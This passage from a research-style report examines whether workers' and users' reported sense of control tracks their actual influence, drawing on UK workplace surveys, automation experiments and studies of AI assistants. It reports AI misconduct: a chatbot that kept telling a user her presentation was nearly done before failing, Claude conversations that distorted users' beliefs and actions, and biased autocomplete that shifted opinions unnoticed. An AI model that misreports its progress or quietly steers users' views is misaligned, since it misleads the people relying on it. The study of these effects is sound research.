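The 2002 analysis found that the economy had not shifted towards jobs with less discretion. Skilled jobs, which usually offer more, had become more common, and allowing for changes in the workforce made the unexplained fall in discretion between 1997 and 2001 larger.

Gallie and colleagues traced the fall in discretion to particular groups. Professionals' average score dropped from 2.48 to 2.23, and discretion fell especially sharply in construction, public administration and health. Among people who used computers for routine procedures, such as printing invoices, the score dropped from 2.26 to 2.08, close to that of people who used no computer. In the model, these changes accounted for the whole fall. But the average had dropped by only 0.07 points since 1997, compared with 0.18 between 1992 and 1997, so the analysis covers the smaller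 part of the decline.

Gallie and colleagues attribute most of these changes to management practices. In 1998, for example, the British government gave primary schools in England a detailed plan for dividing up a daily "literacy hour". A reform like this reduces professionals' discretion without any new machine. More workers also said that supervisors, appraisals and fellow workers determined how hard they worked, while the share who named a machine or assembly line hardly changed.

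Technology may still have played a part. Gallie and colleagues suggest that a reason discretion fell among routine users is that employers can use computers to monitor staff. But people who used computers for complex work, such as design or data analysis, had some of the highest discretion scores. Employers who consulted their staff and ran appraisals and improvement groups also gave them more discretion. The average score was 1.87 in workplaces with none of the five practices the survey asked about, and 2.41 in those with all five. As in the refineries, the effect of a technology seems to depend heavily on how managers use it.

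It is even harder to blame robots or AI for most of the decline after 2012. Henseke, Davies and colleagues note in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that the number of robots per worker in British manufacturing has been roughly flat since the 2010s. The share of workers who had seen new technology arrive in the previous five years fell from 62% in 2012 to 60% in 2017, while discretion was falling. The economist Francis Green likewise says in Cardiff University's *Most employees can work smarter, given the chance* that technical change at work had become less common over the previous decade.

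Generative AI arrived too late to have started the decline in discretion, which was almost steady from 2012 to 2024. It also doesn't explain the steepest losses, which were among women and among associate professionals, care workers and sales staff. AI use in 2024 was highest among well-paid workers and in finance and business services, and it was higher among men than women. Ordinary software that schedules or monitors work could have contributed, since the share of workers who called computers essential or very important to their jobs rose by 10 percentage points between 2017 and 2024. The surveys don't show how employers used such software.

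### Consultation without influence

The British surveys also asked about decisions beyond the worker's own tasks. They asked whether management held meetings where employees could express their views about the organisation, and how much say employees would have in a decision that changed how they did their job. In 2024, 74% reported such meetings, the highest figure in the series, but only 28% thought they would have a great deal or quite a lot of say.

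After 2001, the prevalence of meetings and employees' felt influence moved in opposite directions, so counting meetings would have been a misleading way to track influence. Both rose in the 1990s, and felt influence reached 37% in 2001. It then fell to 26% by 2012 while meetings became more common, and recovered to 30% by 2017 while meetings became less common. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues explain in *Participation at Work in Britain* that the remaining meetings had become better at making employees feel involved. After 2017, meetings spread again and felt influence fell.

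The size of the gap partly depends on the questions. Any meeting counts, but influence counts only if it is substantial, which leaves out the 17% of employees in 2001 who thought they would have a little say. The influence question is also about what "you personally" could change, so someone whose colleagues persuaded management as a group might still answer "none". But these differences can't explain why the trends diverged, because the questions stayed the same.

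Gallie writes that about half of employees saw the meetings mainly as a way for management to pass information down. The surveys didn't record how often a meeting changed a decision, so they can't confirm that these employees were right. They do show that an external indicator isn't necessarily a better measure of workers' actual influence than their own feelings are. An official count of "human oversight" committees for AI could rise in the same way while the committees changed very little.

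### Did the feeling fall before jobs or wages did?

If a drop in reported discretion were an early warning of economic losses, employment or wages should have fallen some time afterward. The table compares the survey answers with general trends in official British statistics.

| Period | High task discretion | Felt influence over decisions | Employment rate | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | Fell sharply from 62% | Rose from 32% to 37% | Rose | Rose |
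| 2001–2012 | Roughly flat, 44% in 2012 | Fell to 26% | Fell slightly | Rose until the financial crisis, then fell |
| 2012–2017 | Fell | Rose to 30% | Rose | Changed little |
| 2017–2024 | Fell to 34% | Fell to 28% | Changed little | Rose slowly |

Employment and real wages rose during the first decline in workers' discretion and kept rising for several years afterwards. They fell only with the financial crisis of 2008, which began in banking and had no obvious connection to how much say people had over their tasks.

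Discretion also gave no warning of that crisis. The share of workers who had seen job cuts in their line of work over the previous five years rose from 30% in 2006 to 41% in 2012, but discretion had been flat since 2001. When it began to fall again, job cuts were becoming less common, and only 29% of workers reported them in 2024. Workers also felt more secure in their jobs as their discretion fell. Felstead, Gallie and colleagues found in *Insecurity at Work in Britain* that in 2017 only 9% of workers thought they were more likely than not to lose their job within a year, the lowest level in over 30 years.

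Workers' sense of influence over wider decisions did fall between 2001 and 2012, before or during the crisis. But it rose in the 1990s and again after 2012, so a single fall that overlaps with a recession is weak evidence that the measure gives early warning. The surveys were also four to seven years apart, so they can't show whether answers changed a year before employment did or a year after.

The robot studies don't show whether a drop in autonomy comes before the loss of jobs either. Nikolova and colleagues measured robots before they measured workers' answers, and they surveyed only people who still had jobs, which leaves out anyone the robots had already displaced. The effect on employment also varies too much between countries for autonomy to predict it simply. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* cites estimates that one robot could displace 3.4 workers in six European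 countries and 6.2 in the United States, but other industries can create jobs that make up for the losses. In the regions Antón and colleagues studied, work became more intense and stressful without any fall in industrial employment.

As a forecast of employment, reported discretion would have given a false alarm in the 1990s and missed the largest loss of jobs in the series. But it may have accurately reflected workers' actual influence, which employment figures don't measure. Workers can lose say over what they do even when nearly everyone has a job, and that loss is closer to disempowerment than a short recession is. Testing whether the reports were accurate would require an independent record of who made decisions at work, such as the observers' ratings that Hackman and Oldham compared with employees' own. The British surveys recorded only workers' answers, so they can't show whether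 actual influence fell before those answers did, at the same time, or at all.

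## Do people who use AI feel more or less in control?

People who choose to use AI chatbots every day often say they feel more capable and more in charge of their lives. Experiments and workplace studies also find cases where people feel less in control, mostly when AI does the central part of a task and the person only passes on the result. Older research on automation helps explain the difference, because experimenters set exactly how much of a task the machine did and measured how much control people felt.

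### Autopilots, mice and joysticks

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft blocked the route, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, dialling it in with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. In the manual condition, the participant did all three steps. In another condition, the computer chose the heading. In a third, it chose the heading and dialled it in, and in a fourth, it did all three steps while the participant only watched.

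A message then reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. They also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step of automation, they judged the delay to be longer, which means less intentional binding, and rated their own part lower. Participants pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, so the press alone can't explain the differences among those three. Choosing and dialling the heading seem to have added to the feeling of controlling the result. But working out a heading also keeps people busier, and busy people tend to underestimate time, so part of the effect may be unrelated to agency.

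Berberian and colleagues also correlated each participant's time estimates with their ratings, and the average correlation was −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it looks that binding and ratings measure the same thing, because each correlation used only four points, one per condition. Any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, so the time estimates might have correlated just as strongly with ratings of boredom.

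In another experiment from 2012, 24 participants moved a mouse pointer to one of two targets and heard a beep shortly after they hit it. The computer either gave no help or pulled the pointer towards the nearest target with mild, medium or high strength. Participants underestimated the delay before the beep by about 17 milliseconds without help and 16 with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 with medium help and 5 with high help. So mild help left binding unchanged and stronger help reduced it, although participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help.

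This result is weak evidence for a tipping point. The overall difference between the conditions only just reached statistical significance, and people didn't rate their control. The help also affected the pointer, but the time estimates were about the beep.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the tipping point by varying the help in finer steps. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the computer displayed the cursor closer to the centre than they had steered it. If *a* is the level of automation, from 0 to 1, then:

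cursor on screen = (1 − *a*) × position the participant steered to + *a* × centre of the bar

At 90% automation, a participant who steered 100 pixels off centre saw an error of only 10 pixels. The formula also gives the participant's actual influence, because steering 100 pixels further left moved the visible cursor by only 10. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed. The table compares these ratings with their ratings under full manual control.

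| Automation | Participant's influence on the cursor | Effect size for felt control | Effect size for felt performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | +0.65 | +1.71 |
| 66% | 34% | Not significant | +2.11 |
| 80% | 20% | Not significant | +2.05 |
| 90% | 10% | Not significant | +2.02 |
| 95% | 5% | −0.54 | +1.77 |
| 100% | None | −0.58 and −0.64 in the two experiments | +1.63 and +1.96 |

Participants felt more in control when the computer corrected a third of their error. They could lose 90% of their influence before their ratings fell clearly below those for manual control. With 30 people, the experiments could have missed a small decline, but ratings at a 90% loss were still well above those at 95%. If reports of control at work followed the same curve, they would rise at first, stay level as people lost most of their influence, and fall only when little was left, which would make them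 a poor early warning.

Ueda and colleagues think that people compare the result they expect from their movements with the one they see. Participants couldn't see where they had really steered, so they took credit for small corrections but noticed large ones. The paper also cites an earlier study in which people felt more in control with help even after experimenters had told them about it, so not knowing about the help isn't the whole explanation.

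In the autopilot experiment, by contrast, ratings fell at every step, probably because the computer took over whole stages of the task. Participants could see which stages they no longer did. Joystick users stayed busy throughout, and the help made their own efforts look better. Generative AI can work in either way. A chatbot that drafts a letter takes over a whole stage, while software that completes sentences as someone types blends its work with theirs. This evidence suggests that people will notice the loss of control sooner with the chatbot.

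Felt control can also rise without people getting more choice. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) analysed data from 34 people who steered away from a cloud of moving dots. The computer imposed its own choice of direction on half the trials. Binding, an implicit measure of felt control, was stronger when the system displayed its confidence in each answer. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) observe that illusions of control are common when people work with machines, and that designers might even want them because they can keep an operator engaged. Users of an AI product that gives good explanations might therefore report more control in a survey even if the product makes just as many decisions for them.

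### Who writes the draft

In a pre-registered experiment by Lee, Yin and Jia, 269 people did writing tasks suited to their occupations. One group worked without AI, another copied AI-generated text, and a third wrote a first draft and then used AI to refine it. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, copying reduced people's confidence in working without AI, their sense of owning the result and the meaning they found in the work. Penn State reports drops of nearly 20% for ownership and 10% for meaning. People who wrote the first draft themselves had similar results to those who worked without AI.

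Copying also made people enjoy the task more and feel more satisfied at first, but this reversed when they went back to working by hand. A survey that asked only about satisfaction could have shown an improvement while ownership was falling. However, the experimenters decided who would copy, and being made to copy may feel disempowering. Workers who choose to copy because the task bores them might lose less of their sense of ownership. A follow-up survey of 270 people found similar patterns in tasks other than writing, which makes it less likely that the laboratory instructions explain the whole effect. But the people surveyed had chosen how to use AI, and those who use it differently may also differ in other ways.

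Feeling that a text is one's own is also different from feeling in control of writing it. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the experience that a result is "mine", and cites evidence that people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that it is theirs. Someone who gives a chatbot detailed instructions for a speech could feel in control of the writing without feeling that the speech is their own.

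In practice the two often go together, because both seem to depend on how much a person contributes. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of an AI-written story when they wrote a longer prompt. In interviews for *From Use to Oversight* (2026), most writers reported strong ownership because they could write their own text and the assistant didn't nudge them.

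People can base a feeling of control on different things. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) found that some writers felt in control because they could direct the AI explicitly, and others because they could keep their usual way of working. One writer said they were "obviously still in control" because they had deleted a few sentences. But a writer can choose which sentences to delete and still leave the argument, the examples and the conclusion to the AI.

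Knowing that AI was involved may by itself explain some of the reported losses. Brookings describes an experiment in which participants judged work labelled as AI-made but did not use AI themselves. The label slightly reduced how meaningful they found the task and had a larger effect on how much effort they wanted to put in.

By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students were more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional teaching. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lee and colleagues' results, since a tutor that comments on a student's own attempt leaves the student with more to do than a chatbot that writes the essay. The persistence experiments suggested a similar difference between people who asked for hints and those who copied answers.

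In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a way of making people contribute before AI does. Their analysis covered 398 people who wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. In one condition, the assistant would only guide the writer until the draft contained a position and a supporting claim, after which it would also write text. In another, the assistant became available for writing after the same delay, whatever the writer had done. People who had to contribute first sent more prompts than those who only had to wait and those who had a standard chatbot from the start. This suggests that contributing early keeps people more involved than waiting does. However, the people who only waited were recruited later, in a separate round, so the groups may already have differed.

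### Fifty-one people who use AI every day

Laboratory tasks last minutes, but people may use a chatbot for years and in every part of their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), from Google's Jigsaw unit and the research firm Gemic, studied this longer experience in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. Between April and June 2025, they collected data from 51 daily chatbot users: 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 40 of them.

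Participants first recorded short videos about three experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices, and many participants took the interviewer through their recent AI chats. In each country, four participants also gave a joint interview with a friend or relative, which let the researchers compare what people said about themselves with what others had noticed. Researchers interviewed twelve participants again later.

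The experience that participants reported most often was a stronger sense of agency. Beacock and colleagues divide the gains into five kinds, and most people described more than one:

- instrumental, or getting tasks done, as when a man photographed a broken door and the chatbot recognised the part he couldn't name
- cognitive, or thinking clearly and forming opinions
- affective, or understanding and managing emotions
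- relational, or dealing with other people, such as colleagues who took a Singaporean woman more seriously after AI helped her prepare for meetings
- structural, or finding one's way through institutions and complex systems

Structural gains were less common than the others. One participant in Singapore, whose son needed autism support services, used AI to learn what to ask clinicians and no longer felt "out of control". But he had become better at dealing with an institution, which is different from having a say in how it works. Participants generally didn't feel that AI gave them more influence over the labour market, government or the technology itself. A German actor and support worker described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. A survey that asked these people only about their own lives would have recorded a gain, even though many felt no more able, or less able,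 to influence society.

Serious errors didn't stop people from using AI. An American business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%, partly by helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student laughed off investment advice that contained an invented figure, saying he had never trusted the chatbot.

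Beacock and colleagues conclude that people judge AI less by its reliability than by how using it makes them feel about themselves. If they are right, feeling more agency is also a reason people keep handing tasks to AI. Reported control could then rise for some time as people became more dependent, when a useful early warning measure would fall.

Many of the same people worried about dependence. One American who enjoyed AI's help with data analysis had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum, and told himself he was "getting dumb". A woman in Singapore used the time she saved for two-hour lunches with colleagues, but feared that AI might become so convenient that she would stop improving. Most participants were very sceptical about AI's effects on society. These worries didn't outweigh the gains they felt at the time, and they didn't plan to change how they used AI.

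The gains also depended on people's circumstances, and those whose lives were unpredictable reported the largest. One New Yorker, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A teacher in Singapore with many friends and interests used AI mainly for administration and lesson planning, and described narrower benefits. A young semiconductor worker reported no change, because his upbringing had already given him a strong sense of control. People who doubted their own judgement had more mixed experiences. One woman kept revising emails with AI and blamed herself for the wasted time. She tended to believe its writing was much better than hers, though she told the researchers she shouldn't think that way.

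A sample of committed users can show what people mean when they say AI gives them agency, and that the same person can have both gains and fears, but not how common the gains are. People who found that AI weakened their control may have stopped using it daily, and the study would then have missed them. Participants also described the change from memory, since nobody had measured their sense of agency before they started using AI.

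Beacock and colleagues also define agency broadly, as something close to an overall feeling of capability and therefore to self-efficacy. They accept that some gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Google funded the study and sells its own chatbot, though the paper gives plenty of space to people's fears. The interviews took place before AI agents became widespread, so they mostly concern conversations in which the user still had to act on the advice.

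### What workers report

Workers also report gains in polls. In an August 2026 survey that SurveyMonkey (2026) ran with the broadcaster CNBC, 56% of workers who used AI said they felt more confident in their skills because of it, as did 73% of daily users, and 45% said it had improved their critical thinking. SurveyMonkey sees no signs of overreliance, because only 6% of users said they went to AI first when they faced a task, while 58% said they first tried to work it out themselves. Those figures depend on people knowing and admitting their habits.

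A survey of 299 employees in UK organisations that had formally introduced AI tools asked about patterns such as feeling confident in AI output after a brief review, deferring to AI and finding it difficult to do tasks independently. Daily users reported every pattern it measured more strongly than less frequent users did. They may be both the most confident workers and the most dependent, since someone can feel skilled with a tool and helpless without it. But the survey questioned people only once and didn't test whether they could do the tasks alone. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a brief review, and a brief review may be enough for a routine email.

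Neither survey can show whether using AI changed anyone, because confident people may take up AI sooner and people who find a task difficult may use it more. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, addressed part of this problem by surveying 313 Chinese employees twice, a month apart. All of them already used AI at work. The questions about AI use focused on extensive use, including whether people used it for most of their job functions and in major decisions.

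Wang and Li adjusted for people's levels of motivation and burnout at the start. Those whose AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.11 standard deviations lower on intrinsic motivation (enjoying the work for its own sake) a month later, and 0.11 higher on burnout. These differences are small, and AI use explained only about 1% more of the variation in later burnout. Before the adjustments, AI use had almost no correlation with later motivation (−0.07), so the result depends on the statistical model being right.

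The link with reduced professional efficacy, the part of burnout in which people feel less competent and accomplished, was stronger, at 0.30. This seems to contradict the SurveyMonkey poll, where most users said AI had made them more confident, but the two studies asked different questions. SurveyMonkey asked people how AI had affected their confidence, whereas Wang and Li asked how competent people felt and compared the answers over time. A worker might believe AI had made them more confident and still rate their competence lower than before. The samples also differed, and Wang and Li used a convenience sample, so neither result settles the question for workers in general.

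AI use and burnout could also affect each other. In Wang and Li's main model, people with more burnout went on to use more AI, perhaps to save effort, but this link became too weak to distinguish from chance when the researchers changed the model. They suggest that AI reduces motivation by weakening autonomy and competence, two of the needs in self-determination theory, but they didn't measure autonomy.

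In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella (2025) used a German household panel that had followed the same people for up to two decades. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI showed no significant average decline in well-being or mental health. When the researchers instead used workers' own reports of their contact with AI, they found slightly lower satisfaction with life and work. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT, and well-being is only loosely related to control, so the study mainly shows that results can depend on how researchers measure exposure.

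### Assisting workers and directing them

These results conflict less when we consider how people came to use AI and which decisions they kept. Most of the workers SurveyMonkey polled were free to choose whether to use it. Only 6% said their employer required them to use AI, while 55% had no official policy at work and 34% could decide for themselves. When a tool is optional, workers who dislike it can stop using it, so those who still use it daily are more likely to be satisfied. As employers make AI compulsory, the average daily user's confidence could fall even if the tools improve.

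Employers can also weaken workers' sense of control by promoting AI too hard. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs*, reports Anthropic's view that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Workers can pressure themselves too. *When does working with AI empower or entrap university faculty?* found that teachers who engaged more with AI reported more enthusiasm that felt freely chosen, but also more that felt like a compulsion, and averaging the two would hide both results.

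People also seem to feel more in control when they keep the final choice. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more options, and another in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Giving orders to an AI agent might have a similar effect, even if the agent obeys perfectly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found work with AI more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results.

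But a person who formally has the final choice can still have little control in practice. A translator who corrects a machine's draft is allowed to change any word, but has little time to do so if the client pays for only ten minutes a page. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* therefore focuses on who makes the core decisions. It argues that when AI makes them, the user's input becomes peripheral and their motivation is likely to suffer. That would fit Lee and colleagues' experiment, where both AI groups ended up with AI-polished text but only one had decided what to say.

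All these people were using AI to do something. Under algorithmic management, software directs the worker instead, by assigning tasks, setting schedules, monitoring performance or deciding pay. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) describes how employers use algorithms to restrict and recommend what workers do, record and rate how they do it, and replace or reward them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, workers who have discretion over how they use AI may reorganise their jobs around more interesting tasks, while those in rigid workflows or under algorithmic evaluation may simply comply.

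People can still feel in control when software directs their work. Lindsey Cameron's *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024) describes ride-hailing drivers whose app constantly gave them small decisions, such as whether to accept the next ride. The company controlled the fares and which rides appeared, but drivers who made these choices all day could see themselves as skilled and in charge. Similarly, Ueda and colleagues' participants kept moving the joystick and still felt in control after the computer had taken over most of the steering.

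Surveys of AI users may miss workers who are managed by AI. In the SurveyMonkey poll, 37% of workers said they never used AI at work. A warehouse picker whose headset announces each shelf, or a carer whose visits an algorithm schedules, might truthfully say the same, because the employer uses the software and the worker only follows its instructions. A comparison of users with non-users would then count some of the people whose work AI controls most closely as unaffected by it.

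## Can people lose influence without noticing, or feel a loss that has not happened?

People make both errors. In several experiments, people failed to notice that AI had changed what they thought or chose. In polls, many Americans expect AI to reduce human agency, although most people who use it say it helps them. Missed alarms seem to be the harder problem for a warning system, because people can keep feeling in control for several reasons while their influence shrinks. False alarms come more often from questions about society or the future, and a survey can leave those questions out.

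### Distorted beliefs and actions in 1.5 million conversations

In the largest study of people losing influence to a chatbot, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, but did not ask the users any questions. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell them that the land is degraded scrub, or press them to put economic needs above nature when that doesn't reflect their own values. It could also draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they send because they're short of time.

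A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was the kind that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every severe case as moderate would still meet it.

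According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations could have severely distorted the user's beliefs about reality, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Mild potential for each type of distortion was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

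The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

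Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This trend comes from a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened over months, so the releases can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

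The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about simple failures and 20 (2%) have disempowerment potential. If better models halve the complaints, those 20 make up 2.7% of the remaining 750. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

### Approval is not a sense of agency

Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. If people also felt more in control in the conversations they rated highly, a survey would show their sense of agency improving while AI was distorting their decisions.

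A thumbs-up may only mean that the answer was useful, kind or quick. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave their partner can be pleased with the reply and still know that they have handed over the decision. Some users tell Claude "you know better than me" or "I can't think for myself". Anthropic describes such people as voluntarily ceding their agency. If they answered a survey honestly, many might report having little control, so the survey would detect the loss.

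Users who adopted false beliefs are more worrying. They kept giving favourable ratings after they seemed to have acted on those beliefs, and most expressed no regret. Ratings fell below average only where users seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values. That drop is partly due to the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well.

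Situational disempowerment also differs from a loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone can act effectively on values that aren't their own. A person whom a chatbot has persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory may cancel contracts, confront relatives and correctly report being in full control of these actions. A survey about control would be accurate but would not detect the harm. The approval ratings are therefore suggestive at most, and Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users about how empowered they feel.

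### Influence that people don't notice

Experiments provide better evidence that people can lose influence without noticing, because researchers can compare how much AI influenced people with how much they think it did. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had 2,582 people write about public issues while an AI suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards, and most were unaware of its bias.

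Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't stop the AI's suggestions from changing their opinions. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people who accept a suggestion have in effect written the opinion themselves, and so treat it as their own.

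Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only suggestions they agreed with. They could reasonably have felt in charge, even though an opinionated assistant had chosen which ideas they saw.

Distrusting AI doesn't seem to protect people much from its influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants had both AI summaries and information from other users. The AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. People who tell a pollster that they ignore AI summaries may sincerely believe it and still be influenced by them.

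People sometimes notice when AI influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), AI advice changed people's decisions more when it drew on their personal context. Their average rating of how strongly the AI had influenced them also rose, from 4.46 to 5.20, an effect size of 0.41. None of the seven other ratings, which included trust in the AI and its perceived intelligence, changed significantly. A survey limited to trust would therefore have missed the influence that the direct question detected. However, averages don't show whether the people who felt most influenced were the ones whose decisions changed.

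### The illusion of control

The psychologist Ellen Langer named this error the "illusion of control" in 1975. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their ticket, and others took the one the seller handed them. When the seller later asked what price they would sell for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Some may just have feared they would regret selling a winning ticket they had picked. But Langer found similar results in other games, and argued that people treat chance as skill when a situation has features of a skilled task, such as choice, practice or competition.

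Chatbots have many of these features. A user picks among three drafts, rewords the prompt and presses a button for another attempt. Each step is a real choice, but the drafts may differ so little that choosing among them hardly affects the result.

Frequent success strengthens the illusion of control. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button, then judge how much control they had over a green light. In some conditions the light came on equally often whether or not they pressed, so they had no control. Students who weren't depressed still thought they had considerable control when the light came on 75% of the time, but not when it came on 25% of the time. The clerk's AI-drafted replies nearly always succeed, and that success could likewise make the clerk feel more in control as careful work stops making a difference.

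Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore (2011) complicated Langer's account by finding that people overestimate their control when they have little but underestimate it when they have a lot. A survey would therefore understate changes in control. Suppose people who have 90% control feel they have 75%, and people who have 10% feel they have 35%. If actual control fell from 90% to 10%, the survey would still detect the loss, but it would show a fall of 40 points instead of 80.

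Daniel Wegner's account of authorship suggests why people make such mistakes about their own actions. Wegner argued that people infer, rather than perceive, that their will caused an action. They infer it when they had a thought just before the action, the thought matches the action, and nothing else obviously caused it. In a 1999 experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and an accomplice of the researchers moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. The participant heard a word such as "swan" through headphones, and the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when they heard the word a few seconds before it than when they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

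Autocomplete can meet all three of Wegner's conditions. The suggestion puts a thought in the writer's mind, the accepted sentence matches it, and the writer's keypress is the most obvious cause. An agent that books a flight while its user is asleep meets none of them, so the user should easily recognise that the agent booked it. However, Wegner and Wheatley's experiment shows only that people can be wrong about one ambiguous action, not that they are usually wrong about what they do, and most everyday actions are much less ambiguous.

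### Wanting less, and judging by a different standard

People can also adjust to a loss after they have noticed it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. This differs from deciding to be content with less, which may be wise.

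The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Very deprived people may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and hope only for what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they live. Sen also noted that people in the Indian state of Kerala lived far longer than people in much poorer Bihar but reported more illness. People who see more doctors and know more about disease may recognise more of their own illnesses.

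Evidence from India doesn't fully support this pessimism. *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) compared Indians of different social standing and found that the least educated reported more illness. They should have reported less if disadvantage stopped people from noticing illness. Both results can be true, because self-reports may rank people correctly within a country and still mislead when two regions have very different standards. A survey of agency faces the second problem, because it has to compare the same country across years in which standards may change.

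Adaptive preferences should distort answers to some questions more than others. Gallup's question about satisfaction with one's freedom is very vulnerable to this distortion, but a question about how often a translator chooses the words is less so.

Response shift affects even that kind of question when the answer is a rating. George Howard and colleagues ran into this problem in the 1970s while evaluating an Air Force workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves more dogmatic after the workshop than before it. Interviews suggested the workshop had taught them what dogmatism was, so they judged themselves more strictly.

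Researchers who study patients' quality of life distinguish three kinds of response shift. People may recalibrate the scale, change their priorities, or change what they take the question to mean. Take a newspaper editor who writes all 20 of the day's headlines and rates their control at 8 out of 10. Two years later, software writes the headlines and the editor changes two of them. The editor could still answer 8 for any of these reasons:

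- recalibration, if colleagues at other papers now publish headlines without reading them, so changing two seems like a lot
- changed priorities, if the editor now cares mainly about choosing the front-page story
- changed meaning, if "control over headlines" has come to mean being able to correct a bad one

Standards can also become stricter, as they did at the Air Force workshop. After reading about the autocomplete experiments, the editor might notice influences that were there all along and lower the rating to 5 without having lost anything.

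### Who decides in the household

The closest precedent for comparing people's influence with their feelings about it comes from development economics. To measure women's empowerment, surveys in more than 40 countries ask who usually makes household decisions, such as those about large purchases or healthcare. *Understanding the Measurement of Women's Autonomy* (Seymour and Peterman, 2017) compared such answers with how autonomous the women and men surveyed in Bangladesh and Ghana felt.

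They measured the feeling with the Relative Autonomy Index, which comes from self-determination theory. Respondents rate from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true) whether they act in some area of life to gain rewards or avoid punishment (external motivation), to avoid blame or win others' good opinion (introjected motivation), and because of their own values or interests (autonomous motivation). The score is:

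autonomy index = 3 × autonomous − 2 × external − 1 × introjected

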